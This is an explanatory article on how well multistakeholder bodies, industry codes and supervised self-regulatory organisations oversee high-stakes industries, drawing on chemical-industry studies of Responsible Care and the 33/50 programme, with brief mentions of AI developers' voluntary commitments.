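# Multistakeholder bodies and industry codes in the oversight of high-stakes technology: how well they work

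## What these bodies are and what counts as success

Multistakeholder bodies and industry codes are used to oversee companies without relying on legislation alone. Multistakeholder bodies bring companies together with governments, campaign groups or outside experts to agree on rules. Industry codes are rules that companies write for themselves. Both spread from the late 1980s, and both may work alongside ordinary regulation or stand in for it where none exists. Chemical manufacturing, nuclear power, securities trading and the internet all have such arrangements, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have been adding their own since 2023. People have argued for decades over whether these arrangements work. They disagree partly about the facts, but a good part of the disagreement arises because one name covers quite different bodies and "effective"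 has at least four meanings.

### Three types of arrangement

A multistakeholder body is a forum in which companies, civil society, experts and often governments share in making decisions or rules, such as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's domain names. Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) contrasts the form with multilateralism, the older practice of leaving global problems to cooperation among national governments. Raymond and DeNardis's *Multistakeholderism* (2015) uses a stricter definition, which requires participants from at least two of four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society) and procedural rules that spread authority among them. An association of firms doesn't meet this definition, because all its members belong to one class.

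MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that studied multistakeholder bodies for a decade, separates forums for dialogue and learning from bodies, such as the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, that set standards for companies to follow. *The New Regulators* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, lists 45 standard-setting bodies that work across borders. Of the 44 that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 43 included both companies and civil society, 19 included governments, and only six included people affected by the companies' operations.

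An industry code is a set of rules that companies write or sign for themselves without a law requiring it. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the trade association of American chemical manufacturers adopted in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members.

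A hybrid body combines private rule-making or checking with public authority. The most developed form is the supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), whose rules are legally binding and whose actions a public agency can approve, change or overrule. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

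These arrangements range roughly from voluntary to binding. At one end is a company's own promise, which it can drop whenever it likes. Under an industry code, competitors have signed the same text and may notice a breach. A multistakeholder body gives people from outside the industry a vote, and a hybrid body adds state power. At the other end is a law, which binds every company whether or not it agreed.

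The line is a simplification. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, prefer a triangle with states, firms and non-governmental organisations at its corners, because two schemes with equally little state involvement can have different people in charge. They also point out that "voluntary" describes only a code's legal status. A company whose largest customer insists on a code has little choice about signing it.

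### The six tasks of oversight

Any system of oversight, public or private, has six tasks: setting rules, gaining members, collecting information, checking it, punishing breaches and revising the rules. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* compares American trade-association codes and shows how much the approach to each task can vary.

A rule can require a result or only a procedure. The codes in Nash's comparison set no performance standards beyond compliance with the law. The chemical manufacturers' code on distribution required risk-reduction measures "appropriate to the risk level" and left each company to judge what was appropriate. Associations also face a trade-off in deciding whether to make a code mandatory. The textile manufacturers' association made its environmental code optional, and about a third of its members took part. The chemical association made Responsible Care a condition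 of membership, which covered every member but gave a reluctant company a reason to resign.

A system can collect information without checking it. In the early years of Responsible Care, companies reported their progress, but only a consultant who added up the totals saw any one company's figures. Nash describes checks ranging from a company's review of itself, to optional inspection by a team that includes managers from other companies in the industry, to compulsory audits by an outside party. What the inspector looks at matters just as much. A management-systems check can establish that a chemical distributor has a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Finding out how its workers unload the trucks takes a different and more expensive inspection, and a group of manufacturers eventually paid for one.

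Punishments also vary in severity: a body can apply peer pressure, name a laggard to other members, expel it, name it publicly or fine it. Bodies can also revise their rules. Responsible Care began in 1989 with no deadline. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee. In 2000, eleven years after the program began, the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and to circulate the ranking only among them.

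The table gives the usual pattern. The hybrid column describes the supervised SRO; looser hybrids do less.

| Task | Industry code | Standard-setting multistakeholder body | Hybrid body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Done, often as procedures and not results | Done, by negotiation between groups | Done; an agency can approve or change the rules |
| Gaining members | Partly done; companies can stay out or leave | Partly done; companies can stay out or leave | Done; the rules bind by law |
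| Collecting information | Partly done, mostly through companies' own reports | Usually done | Done |
| Checking it | Often optional or left undone | Usually done, by outside audit | Done, with a public agency behind the checker |
| Punishing breaches | Often left undone beyond peer pressure; some expel | Four in five have some power to do it | Done, with penalties that bind |
| Revising the rules | Done at the industry's own pace | Done when the groups agree | Done; an agency can insist |

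The middle column rests largely on the survey by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, which took its information from the bodies' own websites. The column therefore lists formal powers, such as expelling a member, that a body may never have used. Only 40% of the bodies surveyed had any procedure for complaints from outsiders.

An arrangement can also perform one or two of the tasks well and hardly attempt the others. In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order that allows certain AI developers to give the government limited access to their models shortly before release, for national-security and cybersecurity evaluation. This arrangement collects and checks information, but participation is optional and the order sets no comprehensive rules for developers to follow. BBB National Programs, which favours industry self-regulation, draws the same distinction in *Voluntary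 Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). It argues that review lets government and industry learn about a risk, while accountability also needs standards and some independent way of judging conduct against them.

### Four meanings of "effective"

When a trade association says its safety code is effective, it may mean that most companies in the industry have joined or, more strongly, that members do what the code requires. It may also mean that members behave differently from how they would have behaved without the code, or that harm has fallen, with fewer explosions or poisoned rivers. Evidence for any one of these is only weak evidence for the next.

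Joining a voluntary programme is weak evidence of compliance because it can take almost no effort. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a programme named after its targets for percentage cuts in releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* reports that a company could join just by writing to the agency and pledging to reduce any of the chemicals by some amount, and that it received a certificate of appreciation. Often nobody can find out what companies did after joining. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report the results of compliance monitoring and 47 required no monitoring at all.

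A company can comply with a code without changing its behaviour, because the code may ask for what the company already does, or for what its insurer, its customers or an existing law would have made it do anyway. Harrison distinguishes three baselines for measuring change. The easiest is the level in some earlier year. A harder one is the level that companies would have reached without the programme, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The hardest is the level they would have reached under a different policy, such as a binding regulation. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. The second is enough if the choice is between a code and nothing, but the third is needed if the code is keeping a law from being passed. Harrison complains, fairly, that people tend to judge regulation against perfect compliance and voluntary programmes against the status quo.

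Even a real change in behaviour may not reduce harm. Canada requires factories to report their toxic releases to a public register, in the hope that publicity will shame them into releasing less. Between 1993 and 1998 the reported weight of on-site releases fell by 30%. But when Harrison and a colleague weighted each chemical by its toxicity, they found that the total had risen by 9%, because factories were releasing less material but it was more toxic. Harm can also move to companies outside the scheme, where a study of members will miss it.

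### The selection effect

The most common way to estimate a code's effect is to compare members with non-members. But companies choose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed before anyone joined. Such a difference, which membership did not cause, is called a selection effect.

Suppose an industry has twenty factories, each leaking 100 tonnes of solvent a year. Ten have careful managers who have already ordered new equipment and will cut their leaks by 40% with or without an industry code. The other ten will cut theirs by 10%. The industry then introduces a code that has no effect on leaks. Eight of the careful factories join, because joining requires nothing extra of them, along with two of the others. Five years later, members have cut their leaks by 34% on average and non-members by 16%. The code appears to have cut leaks by an extra 18 percentage points, but the difference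 comes entirely from which factories joined.

Comparing members with non-members can also understate a code's effect. Suppose the code adds 10 percentage points to any member's reduction, but attracts mostly factories that want cover for a poor record, so that eight careless factories and two careful ones join. Members now average a 26% reduction and non-members 34%, even though the code works.

The 33/50 programme produced real figures much like these invented ones. Participating companies cut their releases of the listed chemicals by 55% between 1990 and 1995, while companies that stayed out cut theirs by 36%. Harrison calculates that the participants' extra 19 percentage points amount to 11% of all 1990 releases, and treats that as the most the programme could have achieved, because companies already planning large cuts had good reason to join for the credit. The much higher figure in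 circulation was the EPA's, a total fall of 55% by 1995. It counted from 1988, three years before the programme began, and included cuts by companies that never joined.

Researchers can partly correct for differences between members and non-members by comparing each member with a non-member of similar size and history, or by following the same plants before and after they join. Neither method removes differences that the data do not record, such as a manager's intentions. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih evaluated two American voluntary climate programmes using confidential census data on manufacturing firms, and examined how much their estimates changed under different assumptions about the decision to take part. An estimate that changes little under several such assumptions deserves more trust than one based on a single comparison.

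### High stakes and the kinds of evidence

Solvent leaks are a convenient example because they are frequent, measurable and repairable. A technology is high-stakes when one failure or one misuse can do harm that is catastrophic, irreversible or both. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that the company responsible could not pay for it. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it faces the same loss whether the damage comes to $20 billion or $2 trillion. Irreversible harm cannot be undone, so learning from it comes too late to correct the rules. Harm can be catastrophic without being irreversible in this sense, or the reverse. A refinery explosion may ruin its owner, but the rest of the industry can still learn how to prevent another, while the loss of a species is permanent even if the company that caused it could have paid any fine. An engineered disease that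 spreads across the world could be both. Irreversibility causes the most difficulty for revising the rules, because most industries have revised theirs after accidents.

Private and hybrid oversight can "work" in different senses, and different kinds of evidence address them. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a company gains by keeping to a code or by cheating, but not how often those conditions hold. Statistical comparisons can estimate changes in behaviour, and sometimes in harm, if the events are common enough to count and the researcher has accounted for selection. Case histories from nuclear power, aviation or drilling follow a single system over many years and can show how an inspection or a penalty led to a repair. They rarely settle whether the industry would have improved anyway, because a new body usually arrives alongside new laws and recent public alarm.

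A more direct test is to place an order that a supplier's code obliges it to refuse and see whether the goods arrive. This measures compliance at the time of the test, but a refusal does not show whether the supplier would have refused without the code. Reviews of multistakeholder forums cover many bodies and can identify recurring weaknesses, but they are only as good as the records they draw on. For AI developers, the main evidence is a set of dated public promises that anyone can compare with later conduct. This evidence mostly concerns compliance and covers only a few years.

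## Why companies would police themselves, and when they would stop

Self-restraint costs a company money, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours, its customers or its rivals. A theory of industry codes therefore has to start with what the company gets in return. Researchers have proposed several answers, which lead to different predictions about which codes companies will follow and for how long.

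### Motives for restraint

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. They cite stock-market studies of the damage. A drug recall by one pharmaceutical company cut the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

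Companies can also be punished as a group. The US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that activists may target a company because it is large and visible, not because it pollutes more than its rivals. If outsiders could see each company's record, a careful company would gain by acting alone and would have less need of a code. Concern for reputation is therefore the strongest motive for a joint code when the public has the least information about individual companies.

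An industry can repair its reputation by impressing outsiders without changing what its members do, an objection Yue and Ingram take up in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. Gunningham (1994) gives a partial answer in *Policing Pollution*, drawing on the chemical industry, where explosions are impossible to hide. He quotes a senior executive who said the major companies had concluded they could not "advertise their way out of it". This answer is weaker for dangers that stay invisible for years.

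Companies also restrain themselves to keep a law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the threat of regulation as a three-stage game. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the cut and decide whether to pay the cost of organising to lobby for a stricter rule. If they do, both sides lobby and a rule results. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods. Companies can prevent the lobbying by cutting just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers. This cut can be smaller than the one a campaign would have won, because consumers avoid the cost of campaigning.

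In the model, companies restrain themselves only when consumers' cost of organising falls in a middle range. If organising is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and companies have no reason to cut anything. If it is very cheap, companies would have to spend too much to keep consumers out of politics, so they risk legislation instead. Within the range, under the model's assumptions, companies and consumers both end up better off than if they had fought over legislation. That is a modest standard, since Maxwell and colleagues also show that such a fight would have produced weaker rules than would be best for society, and voluntary cuts can be weaker still.

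The researchers tested this theory with data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in each US state from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40% over that period, although no regulation required it. The researchers used conservation group membership per resident as a measure of the threat of regulation. Because heavy pollution might drive people to join such groups, they used a statistical method that allows for this effect. States with more members per resident had lower releases. This fits the theory, but those states may also have had more conservation-minded plant managers and customers. Federal law had also begun to require public disclosure of releases in 1987. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of public pressure in general than for the effect of the threat of regulation.

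Maxwell and colleagues assume the voluntary cut is binding, as it would be if a company had built it into its machinery. But a company can drop most promises more easily than it can rebuild a factory. If the cut isn't binding, restraint should last only as long as the threat does.

Some companies want a law and restrain themselves to influence its terms. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) recounts an Alcoa executive's explanation of why the aluminium producer would testify for mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. Alcoa had already cut its emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and it wanted any law that handed out emission permits to give credit for past cuts.

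Buyers can also demand restraint. Large customers are a more dependable source of pressure than shoppers, because they can refuse to buy from companies that have not joined a code. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reports that wide adoption of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in importing countries encouraged exporters abroad to adopt it. In one study of shoppers cited in the book, information about a programme to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy clothes, but had no effect on men or on customers of outlet stores. An insurer could also press a company by charging more to cover a plant that fails inspection, but it would have reason to do so only for losses it might have to pay, which excludes harm beyond the limit of the policy.

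The remaining motive is professional. Engineers and managers in one industry meet, move between employers and care what their peers think of them. On this view, a code works by spreading good practice and making bad practice embarrassing, and it needs little formal punishment. Potoski and Prakash accept that such norms exist but treat their strength as an empirical question. They add that some companies, especially small ones that joined because a customer insisted, break a code because they don't know how to follow it. Training would help these companies more than a fine would.

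### Free-riding and the price of cheating

In a hypothetical industry of ten companies, complying with a safety code costs each company $10 million a year. Each company's compliance is worth $30 million a year to the industry in public trust and avoided regulation, and the ten companies share that benefit equally. If all ten comply, each receives $30 million, pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead.

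A company can free-ride by quietly ceasing to comply. It saves $10 million and loses only its own $3 million share of the benefit it had been creating, so it gains $7 million however many of the others comply. If nothing else restrains them, all ten stop, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if all had kept to the code.

Suppose now that an inspector has a 20% chance of catching a cheat. The expected penalty is a fifth of the actual one, so the penalty must reach $35 million before cheating stops paying. In general it must be at least

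(*c* − *b*/*n*) / *p*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *b* the value of one company's compliance to the industry, *n* the number of companies and *p* the chance of detection. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the penalty has to double to $70 million. If it rises to 50%, $14 million is enough.

Few trade associations could collect $35 million from a member. Lenox notes that fines are likely to raise antitrust concerns, and that a company can escape any punishment by leaving. Expulsion is therefore the heaviest penalty most associations have. In the example, expulsion deters cheating only if a company outside the association would lose $35 million more than it would save on compliance.

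The formula also shows which companies might comply without monitoring. In an industry of three companies, each company's share of the benefit is $10 million, which covers the cost of complying, so it gains nothing by cheating. The same is true of a dominant company that receives a third of the benefit in a larger industry. Lenox gives roughly this explanation for why big chemical producers such as Dow and DuPont kept supporting their industry's code, Responsible Care, while others free-rode.

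The threat of regulation can partly substitute for a penalty. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some companies keep complying with a code because its collapse would cost them more than membership does. In the example, suppose the government will pass a law costing each company $25 million unless at least eight comply. If exactly eight do, any one of them that cheats will gain $7 million but bring on a $25 million loss. The other two still free-ride. A threat to the whole industry can therefore sustain a code without bringing in every company, and the ones left out may be the most dangerous.

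The example so far assumes that each company's compliance adds a fixed amount to the common benefit, but reputation may work differently. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. Suppose the ten companies receive their $30 million each only if all ten comply. A company that expects the others to comply will comply too, because cheating would save it $10 million and cost it $30 million. But a company that expects even one other to cheat will not comply, because it would spend $10 million and still not receive the $30 million.

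Gunningham calls this an assurance problem, and he thinks it may describe the chemical industry better than free-riding does. It calls for a different remedy, because a $35 million penalty would help these companies less than proof that the others are complying. Self-reported figures are poor proof, and Gunningham likens relying on them to letting companies "grade their own exam papers".

He also doubts that small companies will ever see the matter as large ones do. A multinational has a reputation to protect and money to spend on a ten-year plan, while a small producer may have old equipment, thin margins and no public profile. In Australia, the association representing many of the smaller chemical companies withdrew from the industry's code, citing its cost and the risk of having to disclose commercial secrets. Large companies also face short-term pressures, and voluntary spending is easy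 to cut in a bad year. In a 1991 survey of 98 large American corporations, 53% of respondents said that an emphasis on short-term profit kept their companies from doing better on health, safety and the environment.

### Joining for the wrong reasons

Free-riders stay outside a code or ignore it. A lax code may also attract the companies with the most to hide. Lenox attributes this adverse selection to the benefits of membership. A member can cite the code in court as evidence of due care, and tell neighbours and customers that it meets an accepted standard. These benefits are worth most to a company that expects accidents or lawsuits. If nobody checks on members, the company gets this protection without improving.

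Members may also slacken after joining. Membership protects them, so they have less reason to spend on safety, and if many spend less, the "best practice" against which a court might judge them falls too. A code could then make its members more dangerous than they were before. Either adverse selection or slackening can give members a worse record than non-members, but only slackening means that the code did harm.

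Lenox sorts the companies in an industry by whether they join its code and whether they restrain themselves. Leaders do both, laggards only join, loners only restrain themselves, and free-riders do neither. A loner may stay out because membership would associate it with badly behaved companies. The size and direction of the selection effect therefore depend on how many of each kind an industry has. Lenox's remedy for laggards is to monitor members and expel those that fail to restrain themselves. He has no comparable remedy for free-riders, since an association cannot expel a company that never joined.

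Some industries have overcome these obstacles. Yue and Ingram describe the New York Clearing House Association, through which commercial banks tried to protect confidence in one another during financial panics. The banks had cooperated before and knew each other well. Their transactions let them measure what each bank contributed and used, and the association could inspect, punish and exclude members. Few industries have all of these advantages, and Yue and Ingram add that antitrust law and the growth of the state later reduced the scope for such bodies.

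### Codes as clubs

A code is more likely to work if its members receive a benefit that outsiders cannot. Potoski and Prakash develop this idea from the economics of clubs. A golf club can exclude people who don't pay, and, up to a point, one member can use the course without spoiling it for another. Similarly, only members may display a code's brand, and one member's use of it takes nothing from the others. Members' main expense is complying with the code, which gives the public cleaner air or safer plants.

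A code that protects an industry's shared reputation needs every company to join, so that the industry isn't blamed for its worst member, whereas a club meant to mark out the best companies loses its purpose if every company belongs. Potoski and Prakash describe the resulting trade-off, in which stricter standards make the club's brand more valuable but drive away companies for which the reward doesn't cover the cost. But few buyers will have heard of a very small club.

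Besides strict standards, a club needs what Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. It also needs an audience willing to reward members, since buyers and campaigners may welcome cleaner air without rewarding the companies responsible for it. Regulators can supply the reward. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of the American 33/50 programme in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies, although participants had not been promised special treatment. However, Nash's *Government Clubs* reports that the government programmes offering the most regulatory relief tend to have the fewest members, and links this to how agencies design them.

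A club's rules can also change after companies and the public have come to rely on them. The organisers may weaken a standard once it has a good reputation, or tighten it once members have spent too much to leave. They can guard against both by giving outsiders a say in the rules or requiring a large majority for any change. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting a standard and three-quarters of all voting members. These thresholds protect good rules from being weakened but also make it slower to fix bad ones.

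### The enforcement pyramid

Fines and expulsion by a private body have limits that a state's penalties do not. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, therefore put self-regulation at the bottom of a pyramid with public power above it. They describe two such pyramids, one for a single company and one for an industry. The company pyramid rises from persuasion through a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and suspension to loss of the company's licence. The industry pyramid starts with self-regulation, followed by "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state ratifies them and steps in when private enforcement fails. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretion over punishment, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment.

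The steps matter because an agency with only one drastic penalty may never use it. A regulator that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air is unlikely to do so over a minor breach, and the station knows it. With several steps, the regulator can respond to each refusal with a slightly harsher measure and ease off when the company cooperates. A company that would otherwise have kept negotiating then loses by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite expect a taller pyramid to produce more cooperation at the bottom and less use of the top. An industry association can use the same threat on its own members by warning them that a few cheats will bring stricter rules for all.

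The book's evidence is weaker than its argument. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, such as the central bank, which could take over other banks. The theory predicts this pattern, but captured agencies would look the same, and Ayres and Braithwaite say that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential*, suggests that the idea succeeded partly because it flattered regulators' wish for professional autonomy.

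The pyramid has two weak points. First, regulators are presumed to try the lower steps until they fail, as Braithwaite explains in a later summary also called *Responsive Regulation*. This is reasonable only when a failure is small enough to learn from. Second, a code can erode the threat that supports it. Scholars Strategy Network (2013) warns that activists who put all their effort into voluntary campaigns may weaken government's long-term capacity to curb corporate abuses. If government loses inspectors and expertise while a code appears to be working, companies will have less to fear when the code stops working.

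### The case for and against outsiders

Cooperation between a regulator and a company grows when the same people deal with each other year after year, but so does capture. Ayres and Braithwaite regard this as the central difficulty of cooperative regulation, because the usual remedies for capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also damage cooperation. They propose bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, that would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in negotiations with the company, and be able to prosecute if the regulator will not.

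They model the effect on capture in terms of cost. A company that once had to win over only the agency must now also win over every other group with power to act. If there are four such groups and each costs as much to win over as the agency, the company must spend five times as much for the same gain. Some activists will refuse to be bought, and a group's members can replace a leader who accepts.

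Outsiders also bring information and legitimacy. Elected safety representatives, for example, work in the factory every day, while an inspector only visits. A body that regulates its own industry has trouble earning legitimacy. Gunningham argues that a code cannot win public trust without outside oversight, even if the companies' own reports are honest.

Including more parties also slows agreement, so Ayres and Braithwaite suggest choosing a single group to limit delay. This weakens their own argument, since one group is easier to capture than four. A harder problem is that legal rights do little for people who cannot pay for lawyers and technical advice. Ayres and Braithwaite say their scheme will not work where the weaker party lacks both power and information. Groups in that position may settle for symbolic victories, such as a new rule that nobody enforces. In a forum that needs everyone's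 consent, such a victory is likely to be a text vague enough for each side to read in its own way.

Outsiders may also prefer conflict to results. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of workplace safety in 34 American states, which found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. They doubt that involvement was the cause, because the study measured it by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement could itself produce complaints. They expect groups to become more practical once they have real power, but they describe their case as purely theoretical.

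In Maxwell and colleagues' model, by contrast, making it too easy for consumers to enter politics can end voluntary restraint and leave both companies and consumers worse off. This conflicts less than it seems to with *Responsive Regulation*, because the model's consumers lobby for a new law, while the book's third parties help enforce an existing one. Neither argument covers the usual multistakeholder body, where outsiders can vote on a standard but cannot prosecute anyone for breaking it. The case for including outsiders is weaker there, because the power to prosecute was supposed to make capture harder.

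### Predictions

If these accounts are right, the evidence should show that:

- Companies adopt and tighten codes after an accident has hurt the whole industry or when a law looks likely, and let them slide when the danger passes.
- Codes hold better among a few large companies than among many small ones.
- A code with no outside checks and no real prospect of expulsion attracts companies with worse records, and its members improve no faster than similar non-members. If professional norms are enough by themselves, this prediction will fail.
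- Strict codes stay small unless buyers or regulators give members something that outsiders cannot get.
- Companies improve most in the conduct that outsiders can see.
- Self-regulation works better beneath a public agency with a range of penalties it is willing to use than beneath one with no penalties, or with a single penalty too drastic to impose.
- Outsiders change companies' conduct where they have information, money and the power to act. Where they have only a seat, they change the wording of the rules.

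## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members

Researchers have used Responsible Care, the American chemical manufacturers' code, to test whether a code without outside checks attracts the worst companies and fails to improve them. The industry suits this test because only some chemical companies belonged to the trade association behind the code, so researchers could compare members with non-members. They could also use the toxic release figures that federal law has required factories to disclose since 1987, instead of relying on the association's own data.

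### What Responsible Care required

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Companies could meet some of these requirements with little effort. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives the example of the pollution code, which required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

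The Canadian association, which invented Responsible Care, was stricter. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report in *Responsible Care* (2004) that it introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave for neglecting the public outreach the code required. Its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Legal limits on some chemicals, compulsory reporting and a government programme also contributed to the fall. The members had over 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were few non-members to compare them with.

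Under the American code, members had promised to tell the public about chemical hazards, and the association's advertisements ended with the words "We want you to know". *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998) describes how the US Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this promise by calling 187 member facilities in 25 states, chosen because they reported the largest toxic releases in their state. Callers asked for the facility's designated contact, tried at least three times, and had seven questions about toxic chemicals, accidents and emergency plans. At 39% of the facilities, they never reached anyone who could answer. Another 18% answered none of the questions, 21% answered some and 22% answered all seven. The group accepted any answer, however partial, and did not check whether it was true.

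The group had made similar calls to 192 facilities in 1992. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. Openness may therefore have improved a little, although the questions were not the same.

Some of the test's questions were demanding because they asked for the quantities of chemicals used inside a plant. Federal law did not require companies to disclose these quantities, though the group wanted Congress to make them public. A company could refuse to answer these questions and still believe it was keeping to the code. The facilities where nobody came to the phone are harder to excuse. But the group did not call any non-members, so its results measure compliance and cannot show whether the code made members more open.

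### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies, with 3,606 factories, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that companies must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a milder one such as rubbing alcohol. The researchers then estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

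Members tended to be larger than non-members and to concentrate more on chemicals. They also tended to have better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by surveying business students. Members operated in more polluting branches of the industry, and their factories polluted more than others of the same size in the same branch.

This is consistent with adverse selection, but most of the 1990 members had joined the association before the code existed, so they could not have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than comparable non-members, though by a smaller margin. The companies that left were dirtier too. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

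After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, but the gap was small, about a ninth of the typical year-to-year variation in a company's score. King and Lenox then compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, but few companies had changed status, so this comparison relied on little data. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and better evidence that it brought no large benefit.

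The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have reduced non-members' emissions more than members', perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, the code would appear ineffective in a comparison of the two groups even though it reduced emissions. They also suggest that members may have counted their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

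### Correcting for the selection effect

Members' slow progress may be a selection effect, because companies with old equipment may have joined for advice or to deflect criticism. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addressed this with instrumental variables, which are circumstances that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the factory being studied.

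Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining the code costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its factory in Louisiana also becomes a member. The pressure in New Jersey did not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a later change there can be credited to membership. The argument fails if Dow transfers the cleaner technology from one factory to the other, and they had to assume that companies do little of this.

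A company with a single factory has no others to supply such evidence, so for the full sample the researchers used three different instruments: how common membership was in the factory's branch of the industry, whether its owner had been a member the year before, and whether the owner had belonged to the association before the code began. These are easier to challenge, since long-standing members of a trade association may differ from other companies in lasting ways. The researchers also controlled for each factory's pollution in the previous year, which should remove much, but perhaps not all, of that difference.

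Their sample covered 2,735 factories owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. They measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, using employees as a rough substitute for output because there was no public data on output. In a simple comparison that adjusted for size, location and past pollution, members polluted about a quarter more than non-members. With the instruments, the gap shrank to about 5%, with an uncertainty range from 2% below non-members to 12% above. Most of the apparent harm from membership was therefore due to which companies had joined. Any benefit was probably small, since even the most favourable end of the range is a reduction of only 2%.

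The higher figures of 7% to 9% come from estimating the effect separately for different periods. Members' pollution per employee was 7% higher than that of comparable non-members in the years up to 1995. When the researchers used shorter periods, it was 9% higher in 1990–92 and again in 1999–2001, with smaller and statistically insignificant gaps in between. The significant results met only a loose standard, under which chance alone produces a false alarm one time in ten, and testing several periods makes a false alarm more likely. The average factory was cutting its pollution per employee by 6% a year, so if the increase was real, joining would have set it back by more than a year. The case for harm later became stronger, because Li and colleagues cite the version published in 2013 as finding that the code made members' environmental performance worse.

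Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up, though they did not design the study to explain an increase in pollution. Their results for different kinds of factory fit the second explanation fairly well. Membership was more likely to raise pollution at factories that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest factories improved, perhaps because they had most to learn from other members. But only about 1% of member factories showed statistically clear improvements.

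### Accidents

Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal, so its members may have cared more about preventing explosions than about routine pollution. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the code existed. The code could have reduced this harm only by improving the industry's image, or investors and the public could have been responding to safer plants.

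*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members.

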